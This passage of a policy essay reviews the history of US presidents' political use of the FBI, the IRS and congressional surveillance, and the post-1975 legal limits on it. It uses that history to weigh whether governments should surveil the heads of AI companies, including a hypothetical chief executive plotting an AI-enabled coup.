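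On 5 June 1970 Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to review how they collected intelligence on protesters. Their report listed options, and Huston recommended the most aggressive ones. Under his plan, the agencies would monitor Americans' international communications, open their mail, break into the homes of dissenters, step up electronic surveillance and recruit more informants on campuses. Huston acknowledged in writing that the break-ins were "clearly illegal" and amounted to burglary, but argued that they were the most productive method.

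Haldeman told Huston on 14 July that Nixon had approved, and Huston sent the order to the agencies on 23 July. Neither Nixon nor any of his senior aides had signed it. Hoover took the matter to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had not known about the plan, and wrote that the FBI would carry it out only if Mitchell or the president explicitly approved. Mitchell advised Nixon to withdraw it, and the White House recalled the order on 27 July. (The Church Committee also described this as a reversal within five days of Nixon's approval, apparently counting from the order.)

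The plan stalled because Hoover would not let the FBI take the risk without explicit approval from the president or the attorney general. He was no defender of civil liberties, since his agents had broken into the premises of domestic targets at least 238 times between 1942 and 1968.

Much of the plan went ahead anyway. The CIA kept opening mail, and the NSA's watch lists grew longer. The FBI lowered the minimum age of campus informants from 21 to 18 and ordered about 10,500 new investigations, including one of every black student group, whether or not it had been involved in disorder. Charles Brennan, who took over the FBI's domestic intelligence work in 1970, denied that the Huston Plan had caused this expansion and said both resulted from the same pressure to stop the unrest. According to the National Security Archive (2020), the House Judiciary Committee based one of its counts for impeaching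 Nixon on the plan.

### The tax agency's Special Service Staff

A president could also use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, against critics. In 1969 Nixon's adviser Arthur Burns told the head of the IRS that the president was worried about tax-exempt money supporting groups that stirred up riots. Burns gave no evidence that any group had broken the tax laws. Huston and a Senate subcommittee were also pressing the agency to act, and that summer it set up the Special Service Staff to gather information on political activists.

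The new unit got most of its names from the FBI and the Justice Department. One FBI official hoped that it would "deal a blow" to "dissident elements". By the end, its list named about 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations, according to the Church Committee. They included two senators, the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, the right-wing John Birch Society, *Playboy* and the government's own Commission on Civil Rights. Local tax offices closed many cases for lack of grounds, but examined some taxpayers they would otherwise have left alone.

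The tax agency had done something similar under Kennedy. It began investigating right-wing groups in 1961, after the White House and members of Congress took an interest in them, and later added left-wing groups to avoid looking partisan. According to the Church Committee, the later part of this work was an examination of 25 organisations, which the agency had mostly finished by 1966. The Special Service Staff lasted until August 1973, when a new commissioner, Donald Alexander, abolished it because its work had nothing to do with collecting tax. He told the senators that he would like to burn its files.

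### Orders, favours and leverage

The sugar taps and the 17 wiretaps both began with an order from the president's administration. Both had a plausible security purpose, and both produced political material that the FBI made no effort to remove. DeLoach said the FBI "did not decide what was political" and passed on all its data. A president who orders surveillance for security reasons may therefore receive political material without asking for anything improper.

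In other cases the FBI offered political news and gossip as a favour. Hoover sent Eisenhower's staff the advance text of a labour leader's speech and told them about a reception Eleanor Roosevelt was planning for a civil rights leader. He sent Johnson's staff a summary of the FBI's files on a playwright who had satirised the president. Under Nixon, headquarters asked field offices for items about "prominent" people or with an "unusual twist" for a newsletter to the White House. Francis Biddle, one of Franklin Roosevelt's attorneys general, admitted enjoying Hoover's stories about his Cabinet colleagues. These favours helped the FBI keep political support under both parties. After a long telephone call with Jenkins about Johnson's "image", DeLoach told one of his agents that the call might have sounded political but did the Bureau no harm.

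The files could also give the FBI leverage over politicians. The bureau routinely summarised what it held on every newly elected governor and member of Congress, and used the summaries for what it called congressional liaison, which included "selling" hostile members on the FBI. Many members believed that the FBI had a file on them. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, told the House in 1971 that the fear of surveillance could compromise a politician's freedom as effectively as surveillance itself.

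It is less clear that Hoover held this kind of power over presidents. In November 1963 he warned Robert Kennedy that a group planned to publish allegations about President Kennedy's personal life. The warning was useful to the Kennedys, but it also reminded them of what Hoover knew. The Church Committee documented that people in Congress feared FBI files, but it did not document a case in which Hoover used one to coerce a president.

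If an intelligence agency kept a file on the head of an AI company, the first result would probably be a request from the president to see it. The agency would already have collected the information, so the president would only have to ask, as Johnson's staff did with name checks. The closest precedent is the surveillance of the sugar lobby. AI company leaders deal with foreign governments and also lobby Congress, so an agency watching them for foreign influence would also learn how they planned to defeat the president's bills.

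A president who feared a company leader would be grateful for information about him and would probably do the agency favours in return. The agency seems less likely to gain leverage over the president, unless the company leader were also the president's political ally. In that case, the leader's file would contain a good deal about the president, and the agency would have some hold over both men.

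### Refusals, evasions and leaks

Four of the six presidents were Democrats and two were Republicans, so the abuses are hard to blame on one party or one unusually unscrupulous president. Hoover ran the FBI throughout and may be part of the explanation, but he does not seem to be all of it. The IRS, which he did not run, targeted people for their politics under both Kennedy and Nixon, and in the summer of 1970 Hoover objected to a plan that the heads of the other agencies were willing to carry out.

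Officials refused or disregarded other requests too. In 1968 an aide to Vice President Hubert Humphrey, who had heard how useful the squad had been in Atlantic City, asked for another at that year's Democratic convention. Hoover declined and told his Chicago office to report only on violence or extreme action. In 1969 Mitchell refused to approve a wiretap on the columnist Joseph Kraft, although the FBI had already hidden a microphone in Kraft's hotel room abroad. Watson asked for information linking Robert Kennedy to officials in a corruption case and said Johnson wanted no record of the request, but DeLoach made one.

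These refusals came more from fear of embarrassment than from concern for the law. Late in the 1968 campaign, Johnson suspected that Anna Chennault, a prominent Republican, was helping the South Vietnamese undermine his peace talks. The FBI decided not to tap her telephone because exposure would put it in an "embarrassing position". Instead, it followed her and tapped South Vietnamese officials. Johnson also wanted telephone records from the campaign of Spiro Agnew, the Republican candidate for vice president. When DeLoach refused to get them late at night, Johnson came on the line and reminded him that the president was commander in chief. Hoover told DeLoach to keep refusing, but ordered the records checked the next day.

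Leaks and mistakes sometimes hindered such abuses more than officials' refusals did. In Nixon's first term, his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, asked the FBI to search its files for information on Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter (a "name check"). The FBI misunderstood and began interviewing people about Schorr, which made the inquiry public. To explain the interviews, the White House falsely claimed it was considering him for a job.

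Agencies could also resist proper control. In 1943 Attorney General Biddle ordered Hoover to abolish a list of people the FBI might arrest in an emergency. Biddle thought it "impractical, unwise, and dangerous" to judge in the abstract how dangerous a person was. Hoover kept the list, renamed it the Security Index and told his agents never to mention it in their reports.

A president could also bypass an agency that refused him. As Nixon's staff came to distrust Hoover, they set up their own covert unit inside the White House, the "plumbers", which the Church Committee linked directly to Watergate. Hoover's caution shifted the spying to people whose exposure helped end Nixon's presidency.

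### Why exposed cases cannot give a rate of abuse

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often White House requests are improper, because a sample drawn from investigated complaints can exaggerate the rate of abuse and still undercount the abuses. Suppose a White House makes 1,000 requests for information, 50 of them abusive. Investigators following up complaints uncover 40 of the abusive requests and ten proper ones. Abusive requests then make up 80% of the investigators' files but only 5% of all requests, and ten abuses remain undiscovered.

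The Church Committee set out to investigate suspected wrongdoing, and it also favoured the cases most likely to offer a general lesson. Nobody counted the ordinary requests, such as background checks on people the president wanted to appoint. Some improper requests probably went unrecorded because aides made them by telephone to officials who kept less careful records than DeLoach.

The availability of evidence also affects comparisons between presidents. The Church Committee judged that political misuse of the FBI was more extensive under Johnson and Nixon than before. This may well be true, but their aides were still alive to testify, their files were recent, and the Watergate investigations had already found much of the evidence on Nixon.

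The finding that every president from Roosevelt to Nixon received political intelligence is more reliable, because the investigators deliberately examined programmes from each administration. Six presidents are still a small sample, and the requests ranged from filing critics' telegrams to wiretapping a rival's advisers. But a standing file on company leaders would outlast the president who ordered it, so the chance that at least one successor would misuse it matters more than the share of all requests that are improper.

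## Cases in which business leaders and scientists were the targets

Few of COINTELPRO's targets had anything the government wanted, whereas the head of an AI company controls a technology the state may come to depend on. Three past disputes are closer to the situation of an AI company's head: a Senate inquiry into opponents of the New Deal (Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic reform), President Kennedy's fight with the steel industry, and the removal of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer from government work. The useful questions about each are whether the government had a real concern, who gained politically, what protected the target, and what the state got.

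### The Black Committee and the telegrams

In the summer of 1935 the House of Representatives rejected the harshest part of a bill against electricity holding companies. This "death sentence" clause would have let regulators abolish companies that could not show they formed an integrated system. More than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill had reached Congress. The historian David Beito's *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (2018) describes how President Roosevelt sent an aide to find a senator who would investigate the campaign against the bill. The first choice declined because he feared looking like a prosecutor. He recommended Hugo Black of Alabama, a loyal New Dealer who wanted to destroy the holding companies.

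Black soon found real wrongdoing. A suspicious number of telegrams had come from the small town of Warren, Pennsylvania, many from people whose surnames began with B. A witness testified that a utility lobbyist had copied the names out of the city directory. Investigators found thousands of fake telegrams from Warren and elsewhere. Wendell Willkie, a utility executive, replied that the fakes were a tiny fraction of the protests. He was probably right, but the fraud gave the Senate a legitimate reason to investigate.

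A few days later Black asked the federal tax bureau for access to the returns of possible witnesses. The bureau agreed and let him choose the names. According to Beito, most of the people on Black's list could not have been involved with fake telegrams. They included a newspaper columnist and two congressmen who had led the opposition to the death sentence. Some of the returns Black wanted went back to 1925.

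Black then told Western Union that he wanted to search every telegram sent through Washington between 1 February and 1 September 1935. Federal rules required telegraph companies to keep copies. The company refused because it feared that customers would object, so Black went to its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC ordered Western Union to comply and lent him staff to read the telegrams.

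From early October until 3 January, investigators read between 35,000 and 50,000 telegrams a day. Their supervisor told them to ignore personal matters but to pull anything connected with lobbying, which they took to include almost any political reference. The staff copied about 13,000 telegrams. Beito considers a total of five million read plausible, but three months at the reported rate would give about 3 to 4.5 million, so his figure is high unless later searches added the rest. The search began too late to help with the utilities bill that had prompted the inquiry, because Congress had already passed a compromise version in August.

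Nobody told the people who had sent the telegrams. Most of those who found out learned when a senator questioned them about a message they had written months earlier and no longer had in front of them. In January 1936 Black also sent questionnaires to hundreds of people, asking them to state under oath what they had given to the American Liberty League and four other groups opposed to the New Deal. Roosevelt faced an election that autumn, and his internal polls were worrying. Critics suspected that Black wanted to frighten off donors, and Beito thinks the suspicion had some basis.

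Beito found no direct evidence that Roosevelt and Black coordinated the investigation, but Roosevelt did defend it privately. When Raymond Moley, a former adviser, complained in May 1936 that Black had invaded citizens' privacy, Roosevelt gave him a long talk on the precedents. The president's allies in Congress had used a regulator and the tax bureau against his opponents. Congress may therefore be a poor safeguard against abuses in the surveillance of company leaders when the president's party controls it and shares his enemies.

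### What the courts could and could not stop

The search became public because Western Union began in February 1936 to notify customers whenever the committee issued a new subpoena for their messages. One of those customers was Silas Strawn, a former president of the American Bar Association and former finance chairman of the Republican Party. Time's *Black Booty* (March 1936) says the committee had demanded ten months of his Chicago law firm's telegrams. When asked why, Black said he was after "gentlemen who conceal themselves behind organizations and groups".

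Strawn sued, and on 11 March a judge barred Western Union from handing over his firm's messages. The judge objected to the demand for everything, not to subpoenas for particular telegrams. Time reported that James Wadsworth, speaking in the House, called the seizures a form of "terrorism" that led straight to political blackmail. Wadsworth was not neutral, because he was one of the two congressmen whose tax returns Black had requested.

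William Randolph Hearst, the newspaper publisher, sued two days after Strawn's victory. The committee had subpoenaed a confidential telegram in which he told an editor to call for the impeachment of a congressman he described as a communist in spirit. Black, who already had a copy from the secret search, withdrew the subpoena and gave the telegram to the press, apparently expecting it to turn Congress against Hearst. Instead, the release showed that the committee had been reading private messages unrelated to utility lobbying and was willing to publish them. Another committee member then told the Senate that the committee had not used the FCC to get information, although earlier that month Black had received a detailed report on the FCC's part in the search.

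Liberals joined the protest. The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the committee, and the American Civil Liberties Union demanded that it return the telegrams. The FCC withdrew its help, and the House voted 153 to 137 against paying the lawyer defending the committee. Black held no more hearings after the spring.

On Hearst's appeal, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Hearst v. Black* (1936) that the FCC had no authority to search telegrams wholesale for the Senate. The judges took Hearst's account of the facts as true because nobody had denied it. They said a court should have stopped the search if he had sued while it was going on. But the committee now had the copies, and the judges would not tell the Senate what it could do with information it already had, trusting it not to misuse that information.

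This remedy was of little use to someone who did not know about the search. The FCC's agents had finished in Washington two months before Hearst went to court, and the D.C. Circuit ruled only on 9 November, after Roosevelt had won re-election. The targets owed much of their protection to a company that worried about its reputation for privacy, and that kind of protection can disappear. About a decade later, Western Union was one of the three companies that secretly gave telegrams to the government under SHAMROCK.

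It is hard to say how much Roosevelt gained, because there were no polls about the committee and an improving economy probably mattered far more to the election. Beito argues that the hearings spread the idea that a few rich men were behind the opposition. The Liberty League's leaders were so afraid of harming the Republicans that they suspended its operations for the last five weeks of the campaign. The state did learn about the fake telegrams and some unattractive political donations, including money from Pierre du Pont and General Motors' Alfred Sloan towards a rally where an organiser handed out a photograph meant to stir up racial hatred.

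Beito is a severe critic of the committee, and some historians disagree with him. Arthur Schlesinger Jr. thought Black's questioning harsh but denied that he slandered people or dragged in the innocent. Schlesinger was defending how Black treated witnesses more than how he got their telegrams. Black later joined the Supreme Court, where he upheld the right of witnesses to keep membership and donor lists private.

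### Steel prices in 1962

In the spring of 1962, President Kennedy pressed the steelworkers' union to accept a contract that would not push up prices. Roger Blough, the head of U.S. Steel, then came to the White House to announce a price rise, and Kennedy felt cheated. Most other large producers also raised their prices. *Steel Price Rises*, a New Zealand Press Association dispatch from that week, reported that the increase was six dollars a ton and that Kennedy called it an "unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest". On 12 April, Attorney General Robert Kennedy announced that a grand jury would investigate whether the companies had broken criminal antitrust laws.

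He had grounds for suspicion, because competitors do not usually raise their prices together by the same amount. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *JFK and Steel Bush and Oil*, an essay sympathetic to the president, points out that the companies had moved almost in lockstep for years. It also quotes the attorney general's question of whether U.S. Steel was so dominant that it "should be broken up". However, a years-old pattern would not explain why the investigation began within two days of a price rise that the president wanted reversed.

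Robert Kennedy asked the FBI to interview a steel executive and several reporters who had written about a statement by the executive. The Church Committee found that the FBI "complied unquestioningly". The FBI telephoned one of the reporters, Lee Linder of the Associated Press, at three in the morning. He hung up, and according to Time, two agents were at his door within the hour.

Kennedy later described a broader campaign in an oral history recorded after his brother's death. Ryan (1989), in *Memories of RFK*, a review of the published interviews, says that Kennedy ordered the FBI to investigate several steel executives, and that the government subpoenaed their records and audited their taxes. This is a reviewer's summary, not a transcript, but Ryan admired Kennedy and told the story with approval, so he had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

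White House officials also put pressure on the industry by telephoning board members at companies that had not yet raised their prices. The government threatened to give its steel orders to companies that held prices down, according to *President Brought Multi-Faceted Pressure to Bear on Steel Industry Titans*, on the day-by-day history site Realtime 1960s. U.S. Steel withdrew its increase 72 hours after announcing it, and by that evening seven of the eight companies had cancelled theirs.

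The FBI investigation was not the only pressure on U.S. Steel to cancel its price increase. The same site's *Steel Industry Backs Down on Price Increase, Kennedy Triumphant* reports that Inland and Kaiser said they would not raise their prices, then Bethlehem cancelled its increase, and then U.S. Steel did the same. Once large rivals were selling at lower prices, U.S. Steel would have lost customers even if no agent had visited anyone. Nobody can separate the effect of the investigation from the effects of competition, public anger and the threatened loss of government orders.

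Kennedy gained a political victory, and steel buyers got lower prices. The executives' wealth did little to help them in those three days. A company can spend months fighting a subpoena or a tax audit in court, but losing a government contract costs it money immediately. AI companies also sell to the government, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that officials still use this kind of pressure.

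The administration was able to make the steel companies retreat without secret files because it already had the power to investigate them, tax them and buy from their competitors. A file on each chief executive would have let it pressure them quietly and continue after the public had lost interest in steel. Robert Kennedy seems to have seen the danger. Ryan says Kennedy understood that the same power could be used for worse purposes, and quotes him on his ability to decide whose telephone the government tapped.

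### J. Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. Of the people in these three cases, he most resembles a senior AI researcher, because the state wanted his knowledge and feared who else might get it.

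The government had good reason to look closely at Oppenheimer. His wife and his brother had both belonged to the Communist Party. In 1943 a friend told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer rejected the idea, but he waited months to report it and then told security officers a false story. The fear of spies at Los Alamos was justified, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs was giving the Soviets the laboratory's secrets. But the Atomic Energy Commission knew most of the facts about Oppenheimer when it confirmed his security clearance in 1947.

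In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953, had wanted the bomb and disliked Oppenheimer personally. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter relied mainly on old evidence, but President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Senator Joseph McCarthy was then accusing the government of sheltering communists, and the administration did not want him to take up the case first.

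Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing. While he prepared for it, the FBI followed him and tapped his home telephone in Princeton. FBI files that became public much later show that agents heard him discussing the case with his lawyers. An agent in the local office asked whether the tap should continue given this, and headquarters told him to keep it. Hoover passed reports to Strauss, who headed the agency bringing the case and could therefore learn how the defence planned to answer it.

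Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing began in April 1954 before a three-member board that had read the FBI's material in advance. The Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer could use classified documents to question witnesses, but Oppenheimer's chief lawyer had no clearance to read them and had to leave the room when classified evidence came up. The board judged Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed on 29 June, by four votes to one. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the government could have ended his access by not renewing it.

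Strauss and the supporters of the hydrogen bomb gained the most, because they had discredited Oppenheimer, their best-known opponent. The government gained much less, and it lost the advice of one of the few people who understood both the weapons and the policy. The FBI had kept a file on him for more than a decade without producing evidence to charge him with spying. Historians still argue over whether he had been a secret member of the Communist Party before the war, but those who have studied the Soviet records have generally concluded that he was not a spy.

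Oppenheimer's fame gave him some protection. Leading scientists testified for him, he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and in 1963 President Johnson presented him with the Fermi Award of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). But he never got his security clearance back. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision, saying that the AEC had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly.

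The Oppenheimer case is relevant to Stix and colleagues' suggestion that access to the most advanced AI systems might require a security clearance. The AEC ended his career in weapons policy without having to prove that he had committed a crime, or even that he was disloyal. If AI researchers needed clearances to do their jobs, the executive branch could remove one it found troublesome in the same way. It could do so lawfully, which makes this power harder to resist than an anonymous letter from the FBI.

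### Reports about technology executives today

Two press reports suggest that governments have begun to take an interest in the contacts and movements of technology executives. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that several American agencies, including the Justice and Homeland Security departments, had tracked foreigners who visited Elon Musk in 2022 and 2023. Officials reportedly worried that some of the visitors were trying to influence him. Musk runs SpaceX, which does classified work for the government, so the concern was reasonable. The Journal is an established outlet, but it relied on unnamed sources, and its report was about the visitors rather than any wiretap on Musk.

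Even so, a list of Musk's foreign visitors is also a partial record of his own contacts. Musk had become a prominent critic of President Biden during those years. He later worked for President Trump, but by the time the story appeared he had left the government and had recently quarrelled with Trump in public. If the agencies kept their records, Trump had inherited that list from the Biden administration.

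The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, citing unnamed people, that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, though they had not formally banned it. The authorities reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The report is fair evidence that China treats such people as national assets, but it does not show that China reads their messages, though it may well do so.

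### Whether wealth and fame protect a target

Wealth helped these men most when they knew what the government was doing and had time to respond. Strawn and Hearst could afford to sue, and Hearst could also complain in his own newspapers. When Black resumed his hearings, he left the du Ponts alone and called officers of smaller groups that were easier to frighten. He also did not subpoena the telegrams of the *Chicago Tribune*, one of his fiercest critics. Beito is unsure why, but suggests that Black did not want too many powerful enemies at once. The head of an AI company could expect similar caution from anyone who had to act openly.

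Secret surveillance removes much of this advantage. Oppenheimer had excellent lawyers, but the FBI eavesdropped on them. Prominent people are probably also less protected than the surviving record suggests. Hearst's case is well known because he fought it. An executive who learned that the government had embarrassing information about him and did as it asked would have good reason to keep silent, and so would the officials.

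An important target is also worth more effort because he can do more for the government. The FBI could at most get a student radical to give up politics. The steel companies could give a president lower prices, and the head of a frontier AI company could do much more for him, such as giving him early access to a model, providing a version without the usual restrictions, or refusing to serve his opponents. Wealth and fame seem to make people harder to persecute openly, but they also make private leverage over them more valuable.

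This weakens the case for personal surveillance, even for someone who fears company leaders more than presidents. A chief executive might refuse, out of principle or self-interest, to join the kind of alliance with a head of government that nonplus warns about. A president with a file on the executive's private life, debts and conversations with lawyers could use it to pressure him into joining.

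## The legal limits set after 1975 and how well they have held

Most American limits on domestic intelligence date from the decade after 1972, when judges, Congress and the executive each wrote rules in response to the abuses of the Hoover years. A president can rewrite an executive order, and the attorney general can replace the FBI's guidelines, but neither can overrule the Supreme Court or repeal a statute. The executive's own rules have loosened most. Nearly all the limits are weaker when agents can cite a foreign connection.

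### Warrants, records and a secret court

The Supreme Court ruled on domestic security wiretaps in June 1972, in a case usually called *Keith* after the trial judge, Damon Keith. Prosecutors had charged three men with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Agents had overheard that man on a wiretap that Attorney General John Mitchell approved without asking a judge. The Nixon administration argued that the president could order such taps to protect the country from domestic subversion. All eight justices who took part ruled against the government, and six held that the Constitution requires a warrant for such taps.

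Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "domestic security" was too vague a concept to be left to the officials who wanted to wiretap, because they could easily mistake dissent for danger. His reasoning applies as much to a company leader who has fallen out with the president as it did to radicals. The Court suggested that Congress could create a special warrant procedure for domestic security cases, but Congress never did, so investigators need an ordinary criminal wiretap order. The Court expressed no view on the surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

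After the NSA's watch lists and Nixon's 17 wiretaps, Congress regulated surveillance of foreign agents through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show a special court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. It must also show that the target uses the telephone line or account in question. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government. FISA gives extra protection to "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. They count as foreign agents only if they knowingly do something such as spying or sabotage for a foreign power, and lawful speech alone cannot be the basis for that finding.

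The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights, such as free speech and protest, unless a statute or the person concerned allows it, or the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. The last exception is wide because the Justice Department treats everything that its FBI guidelines permit as authorised, but courts can disagree. In 2019 a federal appeals court ordered the FBI to expunge a 15-year-old memo about the people behind Antiwar.com, a website critical of American wars.

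### Guidelines, executive orders and committees

In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi responded to COINTELPRO with guidelines that tied domestic security investigations to crime. Before opening a full investigation, agents needed specific facts suggesting that a person or group was, or might be, engaged in violence that broke federal law. Justice Department lawyers reviewed the full investigations every year. The FBI had more than 21,000 domestic security cases open in 1973, about 4,900 when the guidelines took effect, and about 600 six months later. Most of the drop came before the guidelines, so the scandal probably did as much as the new rules to reduce the caseload. Congress considered writing such limits into law but never did, so later attorneys general were free to change the guidelines.

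Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, replaced similar orders by Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter. It assigns each intelligence agency its role and restricts the CIA's work inside the United States. Agencies may collect information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The order also governs much of the surveillance abroad that no statute covers. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that Justice Department lawyers had concluded that a president could depart from an executive order without publicly changing it, which would mean that outsiders reading the order could not be sure it was still in force.

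The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. By law, the president must keep both committees informed of intelligence activities, a requirement that would have prevented much of the ignorance the Church Committee found in Congress. But members can rarely discuss publicly what they learn, and they depend on the agencies for information.

### How the limits loosened

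After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept messages between people in the United States and people abroad without orders from the FISA court. The White House told only a few members of Congress. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent the vice president a handwritten letter in 2003 saying that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The *New York Times* revealed the programme to the public in 2005. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, and made a version of the programme lawful under Section 702 of FISA.

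Under Section 702, the government could make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The FISA court approved the general rules once a year. The government also collected messages that Americans sent to those foreigners, and the FBI could then search the collection for an American by name, telephone number or email address, which officials call a US-person query.

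Attorney General Michael Mukasey also replaced the FBI's rules in 2008. In the memo introducing the Office of the Attorney General's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* (2008), he promised "simpler, clearer, and more uniform standards". The new guidelines allow "assessments", which are inquiries that agents can open with an authorised purpose but no facts pointing to wrongdoing. The stated aim was to let the FBI look for terrorists before it received a tip. This is reasonable, since agents who need evidence before they can look will sometimes miss it, but the same argument can also be made for watching AI company leaders.

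PrivacySOS, a civil liberties site, cites documents obtained by the *New York Times* on 11,667 FBI assessments, of which about 95% apparently led no further. This could mean that quick checks cleared most people, or that the FBI made inquiries into a great many people who had done nothing. The Justice Department guidelines require agents to retain what they learn at every stage, whether or not it helps the case, and allow the FBI to share information with the White House. The attorney general must first approve the sharing of compromising material about officials and political organisations, or of information about Americans' efforts to influence politics. This rule would have hindered Lyndon Johnson's aides, but the president appoints the attorney general.

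### A chief executive with no foreign ties

Suppose FBI agents suspect that the head of a leading AI company, an American citizen with no foreign ties, plans to seize power. They believe he has the means and the ambition, but they have no document or informant to support their suspicion.

FBI agents could immediately begin an assessment of an AI company's leader by stating that their purpose is to detect a federal crime. Under the guidelines, they may read everything he has published, search other agencies' files, use commercial databases, follow him in public, question his employees and recruit one of them as an informant. The company may also hand over records voluntarily. During an assessment, agents may use a grand jury subpoena to find out who holds a particular telephone number, but not whom he calls. They generally need a judge's order to get his tax returns, under a 1976 law that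 Congress passed after the IRS abuses.

Agents may not collect information on an American "solely" to monitor protected speech, and they must use the least intrusive method that will work. Neither limit would restrict them much. An agent who suspects a coup has a purpose besides monitoring speech. The chief executive would probably never learn of the assessment, and the guidelines give him no rights he could enforce in court.

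FBI agents need a predicate to get a chief executive's call and bank records or to run an undercover operation. A single allegation of a possible federal crime is enough for a preliminary investigation, which lasts six months and can be extended. A full investigation has no time limit, but agents need concrete facts that reasonably indicate a crime or a threat to national security. If an engineer told the FBI that the chief executive had asked for a hidden loyalty in a model meant for the Army, agents could open a preliminary investigation. A copy of the request would probably justify a full one. Agents would have to notify Justice Department lawyers if the subject were a politician or a news organisation, but the guidelines do not automatically require this for business leaders.

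The agents would also have to decide which crime they were investigating, because becoming too powerful is not illegal. The obvious candidate is seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It requires two or more people to agree to overthrow the government or oppose its authority by force.

Only a judge can approve a criminal wiretap, and only for crimes listed in the wiretap statute. In the text published by govinfo, the government's document service, the list includes felonies under "chapter 115 (relating to treason)" of the federal criminal code. The copy on CustomsMobile, a site that tracks changes to the code, had the same wording in November 2026. Seditious conspiracy is in chapter 115, so the statute appears to cover it. The words in brackets read more naturally as a label for the whole chapter, though a defence lawyer could argue that they limit the entry to treason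 itself.

The judge would need probable cause to believe the chief executive was committing the crime or about to commit it. Agents would also have to explain why ordinary methods had failed or were unlikely to work. A wiretap order lasts up to 30 days unless the judge extends it, and the court normally has to notify the target within 90 days after it ends. In an emergency involving a conspiracy against national security, a senior Justice Department official can approve a tap immediately but must apply to a judge within 48 hours. Agents also need a warrant to search his home, read his emails or, since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, obtain long-term location records from his telephone company.

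Seditious conspiracy is a charge poorly suited to an AI-enabled coup. An AI model is not a person, so a chief executive who plots only with his model has nobody to conspire with. Prosecutors must also prove an agreement to use force. In 2012 a federal judge in Michigan acquitted members of the Hutaree militia of the charge because their violent talk did not amount to such an agreement. Proving one would be even harder if the plan were to take control quietly through hidden loyalties.

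Other crimes on the wiretap list might fit better than seditious conspiracy, because one person acting alone can commit them. These include serious computer fraud and sabotage by deliberately making defective material for national defence. For sabotage, a court would have to decide whether a disloyal AI system counted as defective material and whether the chief executive had intended to harm the country's defence. The gap in the law therefore seems narrower than it would be if only seditious conspiracy could apply, and Congress could close what remains by defining the crime better.

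Agents with real evidence of a plot can therefore already use informants, subpoenas and wiretaps, and act within hours. A special programme to watch company leaders would mainly add the power to intercept their communications without such evidence, a power the Supreme Court refused to give Nixon.

### How a foreign investor or employee changes the answer

A chief executive does not become a foreign agent because a foreign government's investment fund owns part of the company or because one of its senior researchers is a foreign citizen. But the FBI may open an investigation because a person or company might be the target of foreign recruitment or infiltration, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything.

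| Measure | No foreign ties | Suspected foreign involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surveillance, interviews, informants | An authorised purpose, but no factual predicate | The same |
| Call and bank records | A criminal investigation and usually a subpoena | A national security letter, with no judge |
| Wiretap on the chief executive | Probable cause of a listed crime | Probable cause that he knowingly works for a foreign power |
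| Search for his name in Section 702 data | Largely barred since 2024 | FBI approval, with no judge |

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI issues on its own authority, usually with an order to keep it secret. Agents can use one to get the chief executive's records relevant to a counterintelligence investigation, even when he is not its subject. If the fund's managers live abroad, the government can also target them under Section 702 for as long as collection continues. The database would then include the chief executive's emails to them, including those about business or American politics.

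The US government would still find it hard to tap an AI company leader's own telephone. Owning shares in his company does not make a foreign government his employer, and the FISA court would need evidence that he was knowingly doing secret intelligence work for that government. But the judge would need to find only that this work might involve a crime. If the court approved the tap, he would not learn of it unless prosecutors used the results against him.

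The researcher has less protection. If he is in the country on a temporary visa, FISA applies a broader definition of a foreign agent to him, and in some cases the government does not have to show a link to crime. A tap on his telephone would also record his calls with the chief executive. Large AI companies raise money abroad and hire researchers from many countries, so agents looking for a foreign connection would often find one.

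### The Carter Page applications and 29 others

Outsiders rarely see applications to the FISA court. The best evidence on their quality comes from the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, who reviewed the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI suspected that Page was working with Russia and obtained four successive orders to surveil him, beginning in October 2016. Horowitz's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people.

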